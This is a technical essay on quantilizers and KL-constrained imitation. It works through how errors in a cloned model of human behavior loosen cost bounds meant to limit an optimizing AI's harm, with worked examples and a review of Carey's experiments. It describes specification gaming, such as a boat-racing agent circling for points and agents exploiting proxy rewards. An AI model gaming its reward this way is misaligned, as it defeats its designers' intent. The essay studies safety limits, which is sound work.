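# Errors in the estimated behavior policy and the safety bounds of density-constrained imitation

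## What a cost bound relative to human demonstrators assumes

Density-constrained imitation is a way of building an AI system that pursues a goal while staying statistically close to what people do. An optimizer searches for actions that score well on some measure of success, but it may not take any action much more often than human demonstrators do. The method is appealing because it guarantees a limit on expected harm. If people rarely do serious harm in a given job, and the system takes no action more than ten times as often as they do, its expected harm is at most ten times theirs, whatever form the harm takes. That guarantee depends on the true frequencies of human actions, which nobody has. Engineers have a record of what some people did, so they fit a statistical model to it and constrain the optimizer relative to that model.

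### The quantilizer and its bound

The constraint exists because measures of success are often right for ordinary behavior but badly wrong for some unusual behavior. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, cites a program trained on a boat-racing game that raised its score by driving in a small circle and hitting the same boost repeatedly, without ever finishing the race.

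In the simplest case, someone must choose an action a in a single situation. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability, and the behavior policy, β, is the true distribution of the demonstrators' actions. The measured reward, U(a), is the score the designers wrote down. Each action also has a cost c(a), never negative, which the designers did not write down and may not be able to describe. They believe that the demonstrators incur little of this cost on average, so that E_β[c], the expected cost of an action drawn from β, is small. In Carey's version of this premise, a good teacher may leave things out of the explicit instructions but must then demonstrate them properly. He calls demonstrations "k-adequate" if their expected hidden loss is at most k.

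Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design for this situation in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A q-quantilizer ranks the possible actions by measured reward, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction. With q = 1, it only imitates. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches an optimizer that takes the highest-scoring action people ever take.

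Write π for the policy that results. An action above the cutoff gets probability π(a) = β(a)/q, an action below it gets zero, and the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains. The central property is that π(a) ≤ β(a)/q for every action, and the proof takes two lines:

- Above the cutoff the two sides are equal, and below it the left side is zero.
- The cutoff action and those above it together hold at least q of β's probability, so the remainder that goes to the cutoff action is at most its own β(a)/q.

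The cost bound follows when one multiplies by c(a), which is never negative, and adds up over all actions:

E_π[c] = Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ β(a)c(a)/q = E_β[c]/q.

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times, the same figures MIRI gives. The derivation does not depend on what the cost is.

Suppose, for a small case, that the employees of a trading desk choose among four plans, and that the measured reward is profit.

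| Plan, from lowest profit to highest | Hidden cost | Employees (β) | 0.1-quantilizer (π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an index fund | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Pick individual shares | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| Trade on short-term price swings | 0 | 9% | 90% |
| Place orders large enough to set off a crash | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost | | 1 | 10 |

A plain maximizer places the giant orders every time, at a cost of 100. The quantilizer places them one time in ten. It reaches the bound exactly in this example because the best-scoring plan causes all of the harm. If the index fund had caused the harm instead, the quantilizer would have incurred none of it.

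The cap must apply to every action because the cost is unknown. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do, the bound fails when all of the cost falls on that action. Carey restates two further results of Taylor's. Among policies with the same largest density ratio (the probability of an action under the policy divided by its probability under the demonstrators), the quantilizer gets the highest measured reward. A policy that gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take has no bound on its losses, because the demonstrations carry no information about that action's cost.

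### Hidden benefits and repeated choices

The derivation assumes that the hidden term is a pure cost. If human actions also do good that the measured reward leaves out, a small average loss among the demonstrators may conceal large harms offset by large benefits, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey shows that when an action's unmeasured benefit can reach b, the bound on expected hidden loss rises from k/q to k/q + b(1 − q)/q. With k = 1, q = 0.1 and b = 5, it rises from 10 to 55. When b has no limit, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee, because any other policy takes some actions less often than the demonstrators do and others more often, and an adversary can assign the benefits to the former and the harms to the latter. MIRI mentions the same weakness, noting that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected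 utility.

MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Quantilizing can make a choice up to 1/q times as likely as it is for people, and this factor multiplies when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of six decisions can become up to a million times as likely, and the harm may depend on the whole sequence. An agent can avoid this by treating an entire course of action as a single choice and applying q once. The base distribution must then cover whole courses of action, such as complete games or documents, each of which may occur only once in any record.

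### Relatives of the quantilizer

A simpler procedure has nearly the same guarantee. It draws k actions independently from β and takes the one with the highest measured reward. It can pick an action a only if a is among the draws, which happens with probability at most kβ(a). So π(a) ≤ kβ(a), and the expected cost is at most k times the demonstrators'. On the trading desk, the best of ten samples is the giant order with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, about 9.6 percent, so the expected cost is 9.6, and the bound is 10. The procedure requires sampling from β but not computing probabilities, which makes it convenient when β is a large neural network.

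Much current practice uses a KL penalty instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖β) is the average, over the actions that π takes, of the logarithm of the density ratio π(a)/β(a). Training penalizes the policy in proportion to this average, computed against a model of β. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats the KL penalty and the quantilizer's cap as members of one family of penalties, which differ in how heavily they weigh the largest ratios. The KL penalty produces a policy proportional to β(a)·exp(U(a)/γ), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the extreme member of the family, which depends only on the largest ratio, gives a quantilizer. The others can raise the probability of some actions much further than a quantilizer does.

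A small KL divergence does not by itself limit harm to any fixed multiple of human harm. A policy that obeys a tenfold cap on the density ratio has a KL divergence of at most ln 10, about 2.30. But a policy that takes a one-in-a-million action one time in five, and keeps its other actions in the same proportions as the demonstrators do, has a divergence of only 2.26, even though its density ratio on that action is 200,000. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) argues that it would be hard to use a KL constraint to keep an agent from near-maximal reward. Carey points out that when actions are continuous, a method that maximizes a weighted sum of reward and imitation may settle on one exact action, to which the demonstrators give probability zero, and its losses then have no bound.

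A support constraint is even looser in one respect, because it lets π take any action whose base probability exceeds a threshold, with no limit on how often. On the trading desk, any threshold below one percent would let the optimizer place the giant orders every time.

### Sampling from people and sampling from a model of them

All of these definitions begin with a base distribution, but the proposals give little detail on where it comes from. MIRI suggests it might be a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, and adds that a quantilizer's behavior depends strongly on how its designers specify the distribution. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* repeats a suggestion that it could be an estimate of the distribution of human actions. A reply in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter calls "How would you actually train a quantilizer?" an open problem.

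A standard way to approximate a quantilizer, described by a commenter on the introductory LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers*, is to train a policy that you think is safe, such as a language model or a human imitator, estimate by sampling what score marks the top fraction, and then sample until an action clears that score. The commenter adds that taking the best of N samples is almost as good. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* likewise calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build a quantilizer, but doubts that doing so is worth much. It argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful, and also requires a lot of computation.

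Engineers usually train the imitator by maximum likelihood, which in this setting is called behavioral cloning. The record consists of pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took in it. The engineer picks a family of models, often neural networks, and looks for the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. The resulting model is the cloned policy, β̂. Finding it means minimizing the average log loss, which is the average of −log β̂(a|s) over the record. If the record were endless, this loss would be the sum of a term that depends only on how varied people's actions are in each situation and KL(β‖β̂), the excess log loss. Fitting can reduce only the second term. With a finite record, it does so only approximately, and only for situations like those in the record.

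Now run the quantilizer on β̂. The two-line proof never asked where the base distribution came from, so it goes through unchanged, and the bound reads

E_π[c] ≤ E_β̂[c]/q.

The left side is still the real expected harm of the system, but the right side now uses the expected harm of an agent that samples its actions from the model, rather than that of the people. If the clone of the trading desk gives the giant orders a probability of 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the 0.1-quantilizer places them 30 percent of the time, for an expected harm of 30. That is ten times the clone's expected harm of 3, the maximum the theorem allows, and thirty times the employees' expected harm. Best-of-k sampling has the same problem because it also samples from the clone.

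Experience with people doing the job also supported the premise that the demonstrators do little harm, and so that E_β[c] is small. It supports a small E_β̂[c] only to the extent that the clone matches those people on the actions that carry the cost, and the record may contain few examples of those actions. One commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* says that one can build a practical quantilizer if one trusts the predictive model to predict the safe distribution correctly. Another gives a reason not to trust language models to do this: their training text includes a lot of fiction, which skews their predictions of what people would do.

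A mismatch can also make the system less useful. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a person and an AI system that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the system cannot solve them the way the person does. If the system trains a model to imitate the person, that model will usually fail to fill in the grid correctly. A quantilizer built on the model will usually fail too, unless its designers choose a very small q, which makes the multiple in the bound large.

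### Carey's experiments with recorded play

Carey's 2019 experiments gave the agent a proxy reward in place of the true objective in three standard test environments. In Mountain Car-RR, a car must get out of a valley, and the true score drops by one at each time step, but the agent's reward is how far to the right the car is. In Hopper-RR, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the agent's reward is the robot's average forward lean. In Video Pinball-RR, the agent's reward is the game score, while the true objective is that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers, since trapping it there is a known way to collect points indefinitely.

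The base distribution came from recorded human play: 901 games of Mountain Car played by the experimenter, 3,835 episodes of Hopper played by Carey and a student volunteer, and 380 games of pinball from a public dataset. Carey's quantilizer ranks the recorded games by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and trains a network on them by behavioral cloning. The network therefore models the selected play, whereas the LessWrong recipe clones all the demonstrators and selects afterwards. In both cases the agent that runs is a network, and it is not guaranteed to satisfy the cap that the selection satisfied.

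In Hopper, the agent could apply forces that the human players could not. Players could apply a force of −1, 0 or +1 at each joint. The networks predicted probabilities for those three values, and the agent then applied the average force under those probabilities, which could be, for example, 0.4.

The optimizers, which Carey trained on the proxy reward alone, reached high proxy scores and low true scores in all three environments, and the quantilizers beat them in all three. The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, only the version with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed the imitator, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball is the only one of the three environments where the hidden term is a pure cost and the theorem applies. The proxy score there showed no clear trend as q fell, although a faithful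 copy of the higher-scoring games should have scored higher. The cloning step is a plausible cause. Carey's methods section gives q between 0.125 and 0.5, but his plotted results go down to 0.01, and one percent of 380 games is about four. A smaller q raises the multiple in the bound and, with this design, also leaves less data for estimating the distribution that the bound is about.

Carey's theorem applies to the exact quantilizer built on D, the distribution of actions from the human demonstrations. He notes two sources of error that may compromise the guarantee in his experiments. The agents have only samples from D, and the trained quantilizer only approximates the exact one, so it may perform worse than the theorem guarantees. His discussion compares the agents' scores with one another but never with the bound k/q. The experiments are therefore some evidence that cloning the better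 demonstrations exploits a faulty reward less than optimizing it does, but they don't show whether a network trained on a few hundred or a few thousand games stays within 1/q times the harm of the people who played them.

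## How an error in the cloned policy enters the bound

A quantilizer built on a cloned policy has an expected harm of at most E_β̂[c]/q, which is a multiple of the harm the clone would do if it acted on its own. To get from there to a statement about people, one needs a limit on how far the clone's expected harm can exceed theirs. The gap is a sum over actions:

E_β̂[c] − E_β[c] = Σ c(a)(β̂(a) − β(a)).

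An action adds to the gap only if it has a cost and the clone chooses it too often. The largest possible sum of these contributions depends on what we assume about the clone.

### Errors as ratios and errors as differences

The most convenient assumption is that the clone makes no action more than ρ times as likely as it is among people, so that β̂(a) ≤ ρβ(a) everywhere. Then E_β̂[c] ≤ ρE_β[c], and the cost bound becomes

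E_π[c] ≤ ρE_β[c]/q.

On the trading desk, where the clone gave the giant orders a probability of 3 percent instead of 1 percent, ρ is 3 and the multiple goes from 10 to 30. A clone within a factor of two of the truth would at most double the bound. These corrections are mild, but the assumption has to hold for every costly action, and it fails if the clone gives any positive probability to one that people never take. A network that computes its probabilities with a softmax, as language models do, gives every action a positive probability, so no finite ρ exists for such a clone unless people take each costly action at least occasionally.

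A weaker assumption limits the total variation distance ε, the largest difference between the probabilities that β and β̂ give to any one event. Add up β̂(a) − β(a) over all the actions that the clone overstates, and the total is exactly ε. If no action costs more than C, the overstated probability adds at most εC to the clone's expected harm, so

E_π[c] ≤ (E_β[c] + εC)/q.

Suppose that people cause a disaster once in a million actions, that the disaster costs 1, and that nothing else has a cost. Then E_β[c] = 10⁻⁶ and C = 1. A 0.01-quantilizer built on the true distribution has an expected cost of at most 10⁻⁴. With a total variation error ε of 0.001, the bound rises to about 0.1, a thousand times higher. With an error of 0.01, it exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because the cost can never exceed 1. In general, the bound is uninformative once ε reaches q. Keeping the bound within a factor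 of two of its value for the true distribution would require ε to be no larger than 10⁻⁶, the rate at which people cause the disaster.

To reach this bound's worst case, the clone must put all of its misplaced probability on the disaster, and the disaster must have a higher measured reward than everything else. A random error would rarely meet both conditions. There is still some reason to worry that they will occur together, because measured rewards tend to be wrong for unusual behavior, as in Carey's boat race, and a clone also has the fewest records of unusual behavior to learn from.

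Total variation is a poor constraint on the optimizer for much the same reason. Moving a percentage point of probability onto an action counts the same whether the action is common or one that nobody takes. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the measured reward become more likely, even when the base distribution is the demonstrators' exact policy.

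### Overstated harm and understated skill

A cloned policy can break the guarantee by overestimating the probability of a harmful action, but not by underestimating the probability of a good one, although the second error may still change the actual harm.

Suppose the most profitable plan at a desk is harmless and 10 percent of employees choose it. The giant orders, which do 100 units of harm, rank second, and 1 percent choose them. Everything else is harmless. A 0.1-quantilizer built on the true distribution always picks the most profitable plan and does no harm. Now suppose the clone gives that plan only 5 percent and moves the other 5 percent to the index fund. The top tenth of the clone's distribution then includes lower-ranked actions, so the quantilizer picks the most profitable plan half the time, the giant orders 10 percent of the time, and something ordinary otherwise. Its expected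 harm rises from 0 to 10. This equals the bound, which is ten times the employees' expected harm of 1. The understatement could not push the harm past the bound because the clone gave the giant orders the correct probability.

A similar asymmetry holds for KL limits. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that if the base model never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, every policy within a given KL limit of the model is within the same limit of the demonstrator. Unless such a model matches the demonstrator exactly, its probabilities add up to less than one. In the paper's proposal, the remaining probability goes to asking a human for help.

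Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study the understating error. They ask why fitting a language model to text prepares it for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and why a lower loss does not always mean better results afterwards. Their answer uses a quantity they call the coverage profile. In the notation used here it is

Cov_N = the probability, when a is drawn from β, that β(a)/β̂(a) ≥ N.

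The coverage profile is the share of human behavior that the clone produces at most 1/N as often as humans do. If the good responses fall in that share, N draws from the clone will probably miss them. Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed.

The coverage profile does not measure how much the clone overestimates the probability of a response. A clone that causes a disaster half the time and otherwise copies people perfectly makes each human action half as likely as it should be, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 2. The clone therefore has nearly perfect coverage as a starting point for optimization, but a 0.5-quantilizer built on it could cause a disaster every time.

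### What a low log loss permits

Let κ be the excess log loss, KL(β‖β̂). The textbook way to get a cost bound from κ is to use Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance ε to at most √(κ/2). With κ = 0.01 nats, ε ≤ 0.071, and the cost bound in the disaster example is 7, far above the maximum cost of 1. With κ = 10⁻⁶ nats, the cost bound is 0.071.

Pinsker's inequality is loose here because it has to cover events that happen about half the time, where shifting ε of probability adds only about 2ε² to the log loss. For rare events the loss grows in proportion to the shift. To see this, sort all actions into two outcomes, disaster and no disaster, and let people cause the disaster with probability x and the clone with probability y. Lumping actions together can only lower the divergence, so

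κ ≥ x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)).

If demonstrators never cause the disaster, x = 0 and the right side is −ln(1 − y), which is close to y when y is small. So a clone with an excess log loss of κ can assign a probability of up to about κ to an event that demonstrators never cause. It reaches this limit when it assigns probability y to the disaster and scales down the probabilities of everything else in equal proportion.

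Solving the inequality for the example, where x = 10⁻⁶ and q = 0.01, gives the following worst cases.

| Excess log loss κ (nats) | Largest disaster probability under the clone | Largest under the 0.01-quantilizer | Bound from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.00031 | 0.071 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.011 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.10 | above 1 |
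| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.996 | above 1 |

An excess of 0.01 nats is enough to void the guarantee. The figures also apply when the harm is spread over many actions, provided that it averages 10⁻⁶ over the actions people take and never exceeds 1. This is because we can flip a coin after each action a, with probability c(a)/C of heads, and treat heads as the disaster.

Log loss is much more sensitive to the opposite mistake, where the clone understates how often people do something. If people do something 1 percent of the time and the clone gives it a one-in-a-million chance, the excess loss is about 0.082 nats. If the clone instead raises a one-in-a-million event to 1 percent, the excess is about 0.010. The first loss grows without limit as the clone's figure falls further, while the second can never pass 0.01005, however rare the event is among people. An inequality of Chen and colleagues limits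 understatement by bounding Cov_N at κ/ln(N/e). At κ = 0.01, no more than about 0.3 percent of human behavior can be a hundred times too rare under the clone. The same κ allows the clone to assign about 1 percent probability to behavior that no human shows.

A clone's likelihood falls by a factor of N for each recorded action that it makes N times too rare. Overestimating the probability of an action that nobody takes lowers the likelihood only by leaving less probability for the recorded actions, because the untaken action never appears in the record.

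### Actions that nobody took

The excess log loss κ can be infinite even when the clone's error is harmless. Suppose people take an action once in a thousand cases and the record has 500 entries. The chance that the action never appears is about 61 percent. If it is missing, plain maximum likelihood gives it probability zero, which makes κ infinite because people do sometimes take it. Chen and colleagues use this two-outcome case to show that an infinite divergence can go with good coverage, because the clone misses at most a thousandth of human behavior. The error is also harmless for the cost bound. The clone overstates the probability of the other outcome by a tenth of a percent, so ρ is 1.001.

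Theorists who need a finite κ often exclude this case by assumption. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) studies a method that clones an expert and then runs reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the clone. Its analysis assumes that every policy the fitting procedure may choose gives every action at least some minimum probability γ in every situation. The paper explains that its proof needs this floor to control KL divergences. When situations and actions are finite in number, the floor is 1/(N + A), for N demonstrations and A available actions, and the cloned policy has a simple formula:

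β̂(a|s) = (number of times a was taken in s + 1)/(number of visits to s + A).

Adding one to every action's count makes κ finite, but it gives probability to actions people never take, which is the error that matters for safety. If a situation with 100 available actions appears 1,000 times in the record and people use only ten of the actions, each of the other 90 gets a probability of 1/1,100, for a total of 8.2 percent. If one of those 90 is disastrous and has the highest measured reward, a 0.01-quantilizer takes it 9 percent of the time. If all 90 score higher than the actions people use, the quantilizer takes only those 90. If the situation never appears in the record, every action gets 1 percent, and the quantilizer always takes the highest-scoring one.

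With the floor in place, *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that with probability at least 1 − δ

KL(β‖β̂) ≤ 6SAH · ln(2e⁴N) · ln(12HN²/δ)/N + 18AH/N,

where S is the number of situations, H is the number of steps in an episode, and the divergence adds up over the steps. The rate is the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but the numbers are sobering. With ten situations, ten actions, ten steps and δ = 0.05, a million demonstrations give a limit of 3.9 nats. To get the limit down to the 0.01 that already voids the disaster example takes more than 700 million. The true error may be far smaller than the limit, of course.

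The paper's guarantee is that reinforcement learning with a penalty towards the clone finds a near-optimal policy with fewer trials, so none of this is a flaw in the paper. KL(β‖β̂) is the right quantity for that guarantee because it is the penalty the expert would incur under the training objective. If the penalty is small, the expert's own policy scores well, and the optimizer's policy must score about as well or better. The final policy falls short of the best achievable reward by at most the sum of the expert's own shortfall, the optimization error, and the penalty weight times KL(β‖β̂). But that reward is the true one, or an estimate of it from human preferences. The theorem has no term for a cost that the reward leaves out, and it doesn't limit how often the final policy does things the expert never did.

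### Why the validation loss does not show the error

Engineers usually judge a clone by its average log loss on recorded actions held out from training. That average estimates κ plus the entropy of people's choices, a measure of how varied they are. The entropy is unknown, so the loss alone doesn't determine κ. A validation loss of 2.31 nats could mean that the entropy is 2.31 and the clone is perfect, or that the entropy is 2.30 and κ = 0.01. In the second case, the guarantee in the disaster example no longer holds.

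Chen and colleagues point out that neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can be estimated in general, since both depend on the unknown density of the data. The one exception they name is when the demonstrator is itself a model, as in distillation, because one can read its probabilities directly. This exception does not extend to human demonstrators.

Comparing two clones on the same held-out data helps a little, because the entropy cancels and the difference in loss equals the difference in κ. The worse clone's error must be at least that large, but the better clone's error remains unknown. Sampling noise also makes the loss estimates imprecise. If the log loss has a standard deviation of one nat across actions, its average over 10,000 held-out actions has a standard error of 0.01 nats, which is as large as the error that voids the bound in the example.

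Even someone who knew κ would know only the total error, not which actions it falls on. Chen and colleagues trained transformers to find paths in graphs, a task where they had the true distribution and could compute both KL divergence and coverage. During training, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did not give the best results under best-of-N sampling. They got better results with a tournament that compared checkpoints by how many recorded responses each made far too rare. Their experiment concerns usefulness rather than safety, but the same limitation applies to κ.

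### KL penalties and the place where the error counts

A KL penalty limits KL(π‖β̂), the divergence from the clone, but what one wants to limit is the divergence from people. Inserting β̂ into the logarithm splits it in two:

KL(π‖β) = E_π[ln(π/β)] = KL(π‖β̂) + E_π[ln(β̂/β)].

The last term is the clone's error, averaged over the actions that the optimized policy takes. Excess log loss also averages the clone's error, but over the actions that people take. Optimizing π changes which actions the last term averages over, and can shift that average toward actions that had little weight when the clone was fitted.

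Suppose people cause an outcome with probability 10⁻¹² and the clone assigns it 10⁻³. This error adds 0.001 nats to the clone's excess log loss. An optimized policy that causes the outcome 80 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the clone, has a divergence of about 5 nats from the clone. The clone's error adds 0.8 × ln(10⁹), or 16.6 nats, so the policy's divergence from people is nearly 22 nats. The error therefore adds over 16,000 times as much to this divergence as it does to the excess log loss.

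Small measured divergences from the clone don't guarantee that the optimized policy is close to the demonstrators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that KL divergence obeys no triangle inequality, so the optimized policy and the trusted policy can both be arbitrarily close to the base model while the optimized policy is infinitely far from the trusted one. For example, suppose the demonstrators' coin never lands heads and the clone's coin lands heads 0.5% of the time. The divergence of the demonstrators from the clone is then 0.005 nats. If the optimized policy copies the clone exactly, its divergence from the clone is zero, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite, even though no optimization has taken place. A finite KL budget is attractive mainly because outcomes that are impossible under the base distribution stay impossible, and a small error in the clone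 removes that guarantee. The paper also argues that in unfamiliar situations, an ideal Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions the demonstrators would never take.

A KL budget still gives some protection against outcomes that the clone considers rare. Let the budget be b, let the clone give an event probability p, and write P for its probability under the optimized policy. Sorting everything into two outcomes again,

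b ≥ P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≥ P ln(1/p) − ln 2,

where the last step uses the fact that the entropy of a two-outcome event is at most ln 2. So

P ≤ (b + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

The table compares a budget of 5 nats with a cap of e⁵ (about 148) on every density ratio. A quantilizer with q = 0.0067 would have this cap.

| Probability under the clone | Bound under a KL budget of 5 | Bound under a density-ratio cap of 148 |
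|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 0.21 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.82 | 0.15 |

The KL bounds are close to what an optimizer can achieve, which is about 0.20 in the top row and 0.80 in the bottom one. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of p, overstating the probability of a one-in-a-trillion outcome tenfold only raises it from 0.21 to 0.22, whereas the quantilizer's bound rises tenfold. The KL bound is less sensitive to modest errors because it was weak to begin with. Large errors still void it. At a budget of 5, it gives no guarantee for any event to which the clone assigns a probability above 0.34 percent, and an excess log loss of about 0.0034 nats is enough for the clone to assign that probability to an event people never cause.

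### Errors over long sequences

A quantilizer that applies q once to a whole course of action needs a model of whole courses of action. In practice, this is a single-step model run repeatedly, so its errors build up at a rate that depends on the error measure.

Errors measured in total variation add up across steps. If the clone is off by 10⁻⁵ per step, averaged over the situations people get into, it can be off by 0.01 over 1,000 steps, which again makes the bound in the disaster example void. Errors in density ratios multiply, so a clone that overstates the probability of each step by at most 1 percent can overstate the probability of a 100-step sequence by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, about 2.7, and that of a 1,000-step sequence by a factor of about 21,000.

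Most sequences fall far short of that factor because overstatements and understatements offset each other. The ratio β̂/β averages at most 1 over the sequences that people produce. But the bound has to cover the worst sequences, and an optimizer that searches for high scores can select them.

KL divergences also add over steps, both for the clone's error and for the optimizer's budget. To keep κ at 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the excess loss must average 0.00001 nats per step. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* measures the optimizer's budget over the whole episode and urges practitioners to do the same. Even a divergence of 0.05 nats per step adds up to 50 nats over 1,000 steps, and the bound on P is then vacuous for any event to which the clone assigns a probability above about 10⁻²².

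In some cases, the divergence κ unavoidably grows with sequence length. Chen and colleagues construct a family of sequence models with a single unknown parameter. For any method of choosing a member of the family from n recorded sequences of H steps, there is a true distribution in the family for which κ is at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter. For 1,000 steps and 10,000 records, this lower bound is 0.025 nats. In their graph task, the divergence at the end of training also grew in proportion to sequence length.

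Coverage, by contrast, showed no dependence on length at the end of training. The paper's main theorem explains why. For a maximum-likelihood fit, Cov_N is at most a constant times the sum of two terms, each a measure of the model family's richness divided by n. In the first term, models that differ only slightly count as distinct, and the term also shrinks as 1/ln N. In the second, models count as the same if their log probabilities agree to within a multiple of ln N. Neither term contains the sequence length explicitly, and neither contains the largest density ratio in the family, so the theorem does not need the minimum probability that *Demonstration-Regularized RL* assumed two years earlier.

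A model that makes many responses N times too rare loses about ln N of log likelihood on each one that appears in the record, so it cannot be the maximum-likelihood choice. This proof does not work for overstated harm, because there are no such records to count.

A weaker result does reach overstated harm. Chen and colleagues also review classical limits on the squared Hellinger distance, D² = ½ Σ(√β − √β̂)², which treats both kinds of error alike. For maximum likelihood it shrinks roughly as the richness of the model family divided by n, again with no explicit dependence on length. A cost bound follows in two steps. Wherever the clone overstates an action more than fourfold, (√β̂ − √β)² exceeds β̂/4, so all such actions together have a probability of less than 8D² under the clone. Every other action obeys β̂ ≤ 4β. Hence

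E_π[c] ≤ (4E_β[c] + 8D²C)/q.

With D² = 10⁻⁶, the bound in the disaster example is 0.0012, compared with about 0.14 when the same distance is first converted to total variation. So length alone does not make the bound useless for long sequences. But for a family with a thousand effective parameters, getting 8D² down to 10⁻⁶ still takes billions of recorded sequences, ignoring constants and logarithms. Better fitting also does little to remove the last of the probability that the clone wrongly gives to events people never produce. If an event has probability 1/n under the clone and zero among people, it changes the likelihood of all n recorded sequences by a factor of only about e.

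All of these rates assume that some member of the model family matches people's behavior exactly, which Chen and colleagues list among their simplifications. Without this assumption, the coverage of a maximum-likelihood fit may depend on the divergence between people's behavior and the closest model in the family, although they find better results for some families. That divergence does not shrink with more data. For example, if the family contains only distributions with one peak and people divide between two quite different actions, more data will not remove the probability that the fit wrongly assigns to actions between them.

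## One-peaked models of many-peaked human behavior

For continuous actions, such as steering angles or the movements of a robot arm, the usual one-peaked family is the Gaussian. Offline reinforcement learning learns a policy from a fixed record of past behavior. Wang, Hunt and Zhou (2022) note in *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work in this area used a Gaussian whose mean and variance a neural network computes from the situation. The network can put the peak in a different place for every situation, but the policy still has only one peak in each.

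### Where the peaks come from

A record usually combines the behavior of several people. Wang and colleagues give the example of experts and amateurs who favor different actions in the same situation. One person may also have several ways of doing the same thing. In Push-T, a standard test, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can go around the block on the left or on the right. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with seven objects to operate, people completed four tasks in whatever order they liked, so at the start of a recording the arm may be heading for any of several objects. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Push-T and Franka Kitchen to test whether a model can reproduce such "multimodal" behavior, where a mode is a peak.

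Pauses add another peak, at doing nothing. Chi and colleagues report that pauses are common when people operate robots remotely, and that tasks such as pouring a liquid sometimes require them. This kind of peak is partly due to missing information. The camera image may look the same when a person is in the middle of pouring and when they are about to put the jug down. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the main difficulties of learning from people, who act on what they have just done as well as on what they see. A model that also receives the last few moments can distinguish some of these cases, but it still can't predict which side of an obstacle a driver will choose when nothing recorded explains the choice.

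### A tree in the road

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of a track, and let a be the sideways distance at which a car passes it, negative on the left and positive on the right. Half the drivers aim for −1 and half for +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The car hits the tree if |a| is below 0.2. A driver would have to stray more than eight standard deviations toward the tree to hit it, and the probability of that is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

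The maximum-likelihood Gaussian has the mean and variance of the data. The mean is 0. The variance is 1.01, the sum of 0.1² from the spread around each line and 1² from the distance between each line and the mean. The model's density therefore peaks at the tree, where it is 1.6 times as high as on either of the lines that people drive. The model gives the crash zone a probability of about 0.16.

If the measured reward favors driving straight because swerving takes time, a 0.1-quantilizer built on the drivers' true distribution keeps the tenth of their actions closest to straight, those with |a| below 0.87. It passes the tree a little closer than most drivers do and crashes with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is exactly ten times the drivers' own crash probability and the most the cost bound allows. A quantilizer built on the Gaussian keeps the actions with |a| below 0.13, which all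 lie in the crash zone, so the car hits the tree every time.

| Model | Crash probability under the model | Under a 0.1-quantilizer | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' true distribution | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0 |
| One wide Gaussian | 0.16 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Right-hand peak only | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.3 |
| 99% true distribution, 1% wide Gaussian | 0.0016 | 0.016 | 0.006 |

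More data would not help, and an engineer would get little warning from the validation loss. With continuous actions, the loss depends on the unit of measurement (switching from meters to centimeters adds 4.6 nats), so a loss of 1.42 can't be judged by its distance from zero.

A model that keeps only the right-hand peak is safe here, because it doubles the probability of each action on the right and so can at most double the bound. It is also needlessly restrictive, since an optimizer constrained to it cannot pass on the left even where the left is faster. But maximum likelihood would never select it over the wide Gaussian. Each driver who goes left lowers its log-likelihood by about 200 nats, whereas the wide Gaussian loses only a nat or two per driver. The divergence in the other direction, KL(β̂‖β), averages over the model's own actions and reverses the ranking, with 18.2 nats for the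 wide Gaussian and 0.69 for the single peak. Computing it requires the drivers' true density.

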